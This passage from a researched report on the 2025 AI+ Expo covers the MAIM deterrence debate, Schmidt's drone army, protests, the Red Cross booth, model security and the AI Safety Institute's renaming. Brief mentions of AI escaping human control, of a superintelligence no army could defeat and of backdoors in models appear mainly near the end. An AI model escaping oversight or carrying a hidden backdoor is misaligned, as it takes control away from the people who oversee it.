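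It is also hard to decide when to act, because AI improves gradually, without the clear signal of a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could advance in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at a large fleet of AIs that develops the next generation with full autonomy. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. The United States has never said which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. That is a fair point about deterrence in general, but Delaney calls even their proposed red line "quite fuzzy", since companies can hand over research to AI one task at a time.

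Sabotage could also lead to war. As Wildeford and Delaney note, the United States suggested in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a think tank with a long history in nuclear strategy, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's attack just before the Expo weakens his point a little, because cheap drones reached well-guarded bases deep inside Russia. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, and destroying a few bombers is much easier than disabling an entire industry.

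Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI programme if it gives in to the threat, and also if it ignores the threat and is attacked, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They expect rivals to begin with mild sabotage and leave time for talks. This is plausible, but it requires both governments to stay calm while one attacks the other.

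Mutual assured destruction kept the peace between nuclear powers because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so neither had a reason to launch one. Mazarr says MAIM "inverts" this logic because it relies on the threat to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The clarification is useful, but if MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

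Both sides agree the arrangement could not last forever. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware and algorithms will eventually undermine it, and that it works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can verify one another's projects more reliably.

Delaney has tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%. The inputs are personal judgements, but the result is low for an argument that supposedly describes the world already.

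Mazarr's alternative would reverse the advice about data centres. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own in case the promise fails. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, likewise want to make the AI industry more resilient. The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI will improve. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, which would give neither side a sudden and overwhelming lead. If he is right, making data centres harder to attack is the safer policy. But if AI could improve itself to superintelligence within months, a fortified data centre that nobody else can inspect would be very frightening to rivals.

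### Schmidt's drone army

Schmidt also described the armed forces he would build if he could start again without the Pentagon's bureaucracy and old equipment. They would resemble a technology company and rely on two layers of drones. High-flying surveillance drones would watch everything through powerful cameras, connected by an AI network. When they saw a target, they would "immediately dispatch" a second kind of drone to bomb it. He said that with this system "it would be essentially impossible to invade a country by land".

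That goes well beyond the evidence. Ukraine has used huge numbers of drones, which have made Russian advances slow and costly but have not stopped them. Schmidt's design also needs a network that the enemy cannot jam, which he described as "presumably designed to be un-jammable". In the published quotations, he does not mention a person who approves the strike. When he praised the Pentagon's Project Maven, he did say that software should do the searching and alert a human when it finds something. But he was describing a system for finding things, which is separate from deciding to bomb them.

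Schmidt was more convincing when he said that the United States lacked a good defence against enemy drones. He wanted swarms of defensive drones to protect American assets, and said many of the companies eager to build them were "here at our show". He then asked for "a small amount of the government's money" for their industry. He also recommended a visit to the drone cage, where young competitors were beating "much bigger adults".

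Schmidt was openly asking for public money on behalf of some of the Expo's exhibitors, and he chairs the nonprofit that charges them for their booths. His proposal may still be good policy, and the generals had made similar arguments. None of the three accounts of the talk discusses whether Schmidt had money in drone companies, but he did have other business interests close to his subject. Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), from a month before the Expo, introduces him as chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space. By January 2026 he had also launched Bolt Data & Energy, a power and data-centre business, according to Blum's *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (2026).

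## Where AI safety, the laws of war and protest appeared

People at the Expo had four main worries about AI: how armies would use it, whether someone could steal or corrupt the models, whether humans could keep control of much more advanced systems, and whether an event that promotes military AI should take place at all. Protesters raised their objections during talks. Worries about war and security came up mainly at booths and in interviews on the exhibition floor. Published accounts contain very little about losing control of advanced AI.

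### "No tech for genocide"

Three members of Code Pink, an American anti-war group, interrupted Schmidt's keynote on Tuesday. Poulson (2025), in *Code Pink disrupts former Google CEO's interview at his DC AI expo*, writes that they held up two Palestinian flags, chanted "No Tech for Genocide" and said Google was profiting from the killing of innocent people, before they were forcibly removed. Goldman places the chanting outside. Both accounts may be right. Combs (2025), in *Red Cross booth at AI defence conference offers stark reminder*, also mentions protesters interrupting speeches and panels.

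The complaint about Google concerned Project Nimbus, a billion-dollar contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Schmidt had not run Google since 2011, but Google sponsored the Expo. The Israeli embassy shared a booth there with MIND Israel, a think tank led by Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence.

On Monday, Code Pink interrupted Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who runs Palantir's defence business, and Condoleezza Rice, whom it blamed for deaths in the Iraq war. On Wednesday, a lone protester disrupted a panel on AI cooperation between the American and Israeli militaries. Anne Neuberger, a former US cybersecurity official on the panel, told the audience she was scared because she was visibly Jewish and had seen no security on the way in. Code Pink and another group, No Tech for Apartheid,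 also demonstrated in front of Google's booth.

Poulson, in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*, counts at least five disruptions in three days. The expo included a job fair, and Olivia DiNucci, a Code Pink organiser, told him that the group wanted to persuade people looking for their first jobs in the industry to work on "life affirming things and social needs" instead.

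Poulson also describes a dispute over press access in which he was involved. He says Palantir removed Jessica Le Masurier, a France 24 correspondent who had questioned the company on camera about a $30 million change to its contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. Palantir staff then had guards remove Poulson and another journalist, Max Blumenthal, for filming her removal. SCSP said that nobody could film without explicit permission. Both men got back in by promising to follow this rule, but about an hour later Blumenthal had to leave for good after asking Yadlin about the killing of Palestinian civilians.

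Poulson is openly hostile to the event and does not quote Palantir's account. Rules on filming are common at conferences, and SCSP had reason to want its speakers heard. But he thought he might be the only critical journalist left by Wednesday, which would help explain why there is so little independent reporting.

The first edition had drawn similar criticism. The title of The Wire China's *What Happened At America’s Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024) refers to Beijing's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces, which American officials often condemn. The article opens with a Palantir employee demonstrating a map of an alarming scenario near Taiwan's Kinmen island, under a sign that read "To Empower Warfighters". Caroline Haskins covered that year's Expo for The Guardian, and Poulson says Palantir staff tried to intimidate her when she returned in 2025.

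Poulson's *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China* calls the 2024 Expo a gathering of the people driving the militarisation of AI, with competition with China as its stated purpose. At one session that year, General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sat beside Schmidt and warned against self-righteousness about Gaza, saying that "we, the United States, killed a lot of innocent people" in Mosul and Raqqa. The remark was candid, but the deaths in those cities are a poor defence of civilian deaths in Gaza.

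Neither Goldman nor Poulson reports a direct reply from SCSP to the charge that it promotes military AI. Bajraktari told Goldman that the Expo was about building a community of companies, universities and government. Schmidt came closer to an answer when he praised the young drone pilots and said they were inventing the future "with or without us". He seemed to mean that the United States should take part because the technology is coming anyway. That is a reason to develop drones, but it does not establish which armies should have them or what rules they should follow.

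### The Red Cross booth

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of armed conflict, had a booth among those of defence contractors and technology companies. Graffiti-style lettering at the booth read, "Does AI make wars better or worse?" Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC legal adviser, told Combs that new technology does not free anyone from the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC wanted to remind people at the Expo of the rules.

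Horowitz did not oppose all military AI. He said it could help armies know better where hospitals and critical infrastructure are, so that they don't attack them. This would prevent mistakes, though it would not stop an army from attacking a hospital deliberately.

The ICRC had just sent the UN Secretary-General recommendations on military AI, covering autonomous weapons, the use of AI to speed up military decisions, and the faster spread of false information, which can encourage violence. Horowitz prioritised keeping human control and judgement in decision-support systems, which analyse information for commanders and may recommend what to do. Even when a person makes the final decision, such a system can influence it, because a commander in a hurry may simply accept the recommendation.

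ICRC (2025) published some of the visitors' answers as a podcast, which has the participants' fullest replies to the criticism of military AI. Daniel Kofman, who runs Mara, which builds drones that stop other drones, called AI in war inevitable, "frightening" and "inhuman in a way", but added that artillery is inhuman too. He argued that more precise weapons could be less destructive. His company was considering payloads that leave no unexploded munitions behind, so that it could protect civilian areas.

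Aaron Brown of Lumbra, which makes AI tools for intelligence analysts, used Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers to argue that cheap drones can both endanger and protect people. He said they had made war more lethal by letting a small country destroy a big country's aircraft on the ground, but had also stopped those aircraft from bombing anyone. Russia, however, can buy cheap drones too. Dominick Romano of the United States National Drone Association, which ran the drone races, said that drones can deliver food and supplies in a war but have also made the world far more dangerous.

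The longest interview was with Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. He distinguished three levels of human control:

- **In the loop:** a person manages almost every decision.
- **On the loop:** a person observes the machine's decisions.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine decides without a person.

Montgomery believed that American forces were not authorised to take the human out of the loop. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is less strict, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a person watching every attack.

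He also acknowledged that AI's speed will make it harder for a commander to judge whether an action is right, which weakens his reassurance. Someone with two seconds to stop a strike is formally on the loop but has hardly any time to check the target.

Montgomery concluded that AI would be slightly positive overall, provided that recovery from war is counted too. He thought it could help aid agencies manage broken supply chains and predict where refugees will go. He also warned that sellers put "AI" in front of whatever they were already selling. Dominique Maria Bonessi, the podcast's host, said that several people at the Expo had already tried to sell her software for tracking refugees.

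The ICRC made a more commercial argument to visitors who did not care much about distant civilians. Bonessi asked companies whether their work in a conflict could make them legally liable or turn their staff and buildings into targets. One company told her that a software engineer was in charge of risk, but it had no good answer when she asked about legal risk.

Companies may not know how an army uses their products. Combs reports that Microsoft had reviewed accusations that its AI was harming civilians in Gaza and found "no evidence" of this. The review could not rule out harm because, as Microsoft said, customers can run its software on their own secure military networks, which limited what it could check.

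In *AI+ Expo 2025: Three Key Takeaways*, written for the Association for Manufacturing Technology, LaMarca (2025) describes a "Geneva Convention booth", almost certainly the ICRC's, as artistic and haunting. He had never seen an exhibit like it, and thought it turned attention from what the technology can do to who is responsible for it. Luke Miller, a student and wargames club member, told Goldman that this was "supposed to be a sobering moment" and that Ukraine's drone attack should worry people.

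### Stolen models and secret persuasion

Montgomery wanted the government to require strong physical and digital security for AI companies, especially for their model weights. He compared this protection to that of a weapons laboratory. He said the theft of a current model was beginning to have serious consequences for national security.

He had worked with Congress on such rules and said the big AI companies had successfully resisted them. According to him, the companies say they have security under control while reporting thefts to their own boards or shareholders. He named no company or incident, and the podcast includes no reply from the industry. OpenAI delivered a model to Los Alamos by hand, which shows that it could take great care with one copy but doesn't show how well it guarded the others.

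Tighter security would also undermine the deterrence scheme Schmidt has proposed, a side effect that Montgomery did not discuss.

Bonessi also mentioned a Purdue University professor who had spoken at the Expo about how easily people can hack or manipulate AI. The professor wanted researchers to work on these weaknesses before companies deploy AI more widely, and Montgomery agreed.

At least one booth was about AI safety. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founders include Google and Microsoft, invited visitors to booth 622 to learn about "security, transparency, and trust in AI systems". CoSAI (2025) announced the booth in a short notice the month before but gave no details of what it would show. Poulson also noticed a booth for Dreadnode, which he describes as an AI-based offensive cyber company.

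Two stage sessions touched on covert persuasion, another form of misuse. In the first, about political dissidents, speakers described chatbots that would imitate opponents such as Vladimir Putin. Albert Cevallos of CANVAS, an organisation that supports nonviolent activism, warned that these chatbots raised privacy and legal problems that nobody had discussed. His is one of the few specific warnings about an AI product recorded from the 2025 stages.

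The second was "Battleground AI", a panel run by Montgomery's institute on Wednesday. Montgomery argued that the United States had unilaterally given up on information operations, meaning efforts to influence what people in other countries believe. Poulson objected from the audience that special forces had a contract worth up to $500 million over five years for such work. Montgomery doubted it had produced even $5 million worth of results. He recalled failing to persuade the government to pay people to write about the environmental damage from China's island-building in the South China Sea.

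Those stories would have been true, whereas the ICRC's recommendations are about false and misleading information. But readers would not have known who paid for the stories, and AI makes both kinds of campaign cheaper. According to Poulson, the panel wanted the United States to do more of this work, and he reports no discussion of limits.

### Losing control of advanced AI

Searches found no 2025 session on frontier AI risk (the dangers of the most capable models) or on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it might cause harm). Such sessions may still have taken place, because the full agenda is missing and journalists described only a small part of the programme. NewsUSA directs readers to recordings on YouTube, so better evidence may well exist.

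Visitors' accounts mention AI safety and regulation only vaguely. LaMarca reports "thoughtful calls for AI safety standards" but does not say who made them. *Inside AI+ Expo 2025* (2025), by the public relations firm Qorvis, mentions discussions of regulation without naming a speaker. Goldman does not report that Schmidt discussed loss of control in his keynote, although Schmidt covers it in his paper with Hendrycks and Wang.

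Bonessi raised with Montgomery the related fear of a cyberwar between bots with no human involved. He told her that she was imagining things and that "the robots aren't coming". He said cyber defence was losing because people choose bad passwords and click on bad links. Those mistakes explain many break-ins, but they don't rule out attack and defence both becoming automatic.

The 2024 event is better documented. On its first day, Elham Tabassi gave a keynote interview as chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and chief technology officer of the new US AI Safety Institute, according to Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024). She argued that knowing what other countries' AI can do is better for national security than guessing. She also wanted people to manage AI's risks together, according to Washington AI Network's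 *NIST’s Chief AI Advisor Elham Tabassi Discusses the U.S. Government’s AI Efforts* (2024).

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also held a roundtable on trust and safety in a full room that year. Its account (IST, 2024), published on 17 May, places the event in the previous week, which matches the Expo's dates. The dozen participants came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Samsung, and from investors, universities and civil society. They discussed harms to consumers: biased decisions on credit and insurance, fake pornography used for extortion, fraud with cloned voices, and misinformation.

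Govind Shivkumar of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, wanted $100 million of federal money for a trust and safety unit and the same amount from companies. Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute said that people usually examine one company or one use of AI at a time and think too little about how AI systems will affect one another. Dave Willner of Stanford argued that only new AI tools would be fast enough to deal with the problems AI creates. This was a public discussion of what could go wrong and who should fix it, though none of it was about AI escaping human control.

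Several participants were hopeful about the AI Safety Institute, which the government was renaming by the time of the second Expo. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI called it a promising place to work out how to test AI, and Shivkumar wanted people to petition for its funding.

### The AI Safety Institute loses "safety"

On 3 June, the day Schmidt spoke, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) does not mention the Expo, and no source connects the announcement to it.

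The institute's future had looked doubtful for months. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that the institute's first director resigned in February and that its staff lost their places in the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris. In late May the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Lutnick in support of the institute, stressing that it could help the United States understand and prepare for China's progress in AI.

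Much of the practical work continued under CAISI, which stayed within NIST and would still be the industry's main contact in government. It would make voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and write security guidelines.

CAISI's new remit gives much more weight to competition. It would compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a model) in adversaries' AI, and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. It would also oppose other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

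CAISI's remit does not include the word "safety", nor does it mention loss of human control or the bias and consumer harms that the 2024 roundtable discussed. CAISI could still study loss of control, because its list of risks begins with "such as" and so is not exhaustive, but the instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" favours dangers that researchers can already show in a test. Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited" by earlier standards, although the institute's testing was voluntary.

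CAISI did appear at the 2026 Expo, where Stevie Bergman, one of its officials, said that organisations need to be able to evaluate AI systems before adopting them, according to GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). NIST was also at the 2025 Expo, according to LaMarca, but he does not say what it presented.

### A smaller conference the weekend before

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, held a separate conference in Washington on 31 May and 1 June, ending the day before the Expo opened. According to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025), more than 150 researchers, other technical experts and policymakers attended, about 1% of the number at the Expo. The think tanks RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Foundation for American Innovation were partners.

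Many of its subjects would have suited the Expo, including energy, national defence, data centre security and export controls on chips. But it also covered safety evaluations and ways to build controls into hardware, and its speakers proposed binding rules. Representative Bill Foster presented a bill that would require chips to verify their location, to prevent smugglers from moving them abroad undetected. New York's proposed RAISE Act would require frontier AI companies to write safety plans and submit to outside audits. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, was one of the keynote speakers.

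The House of Representatives had just passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that could have blocked a law like New York's. CSET thought the ban was unlikely to survive the Senate. Speakers at the conference said governments had about 1,000 days to set effective rules.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, used his keynote to call for an alliance between "acceleration and altruism". He is much blunter about the danger in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, where he warns that once a superintelligence escapes human control, "no army can defeat it". He wants to mobilise the country to "protect, promote, and prepare", so he shares the Expo's concern with national strength. But he thinks the enemy could be the AI itself, and supplying drones faster would not help against that.
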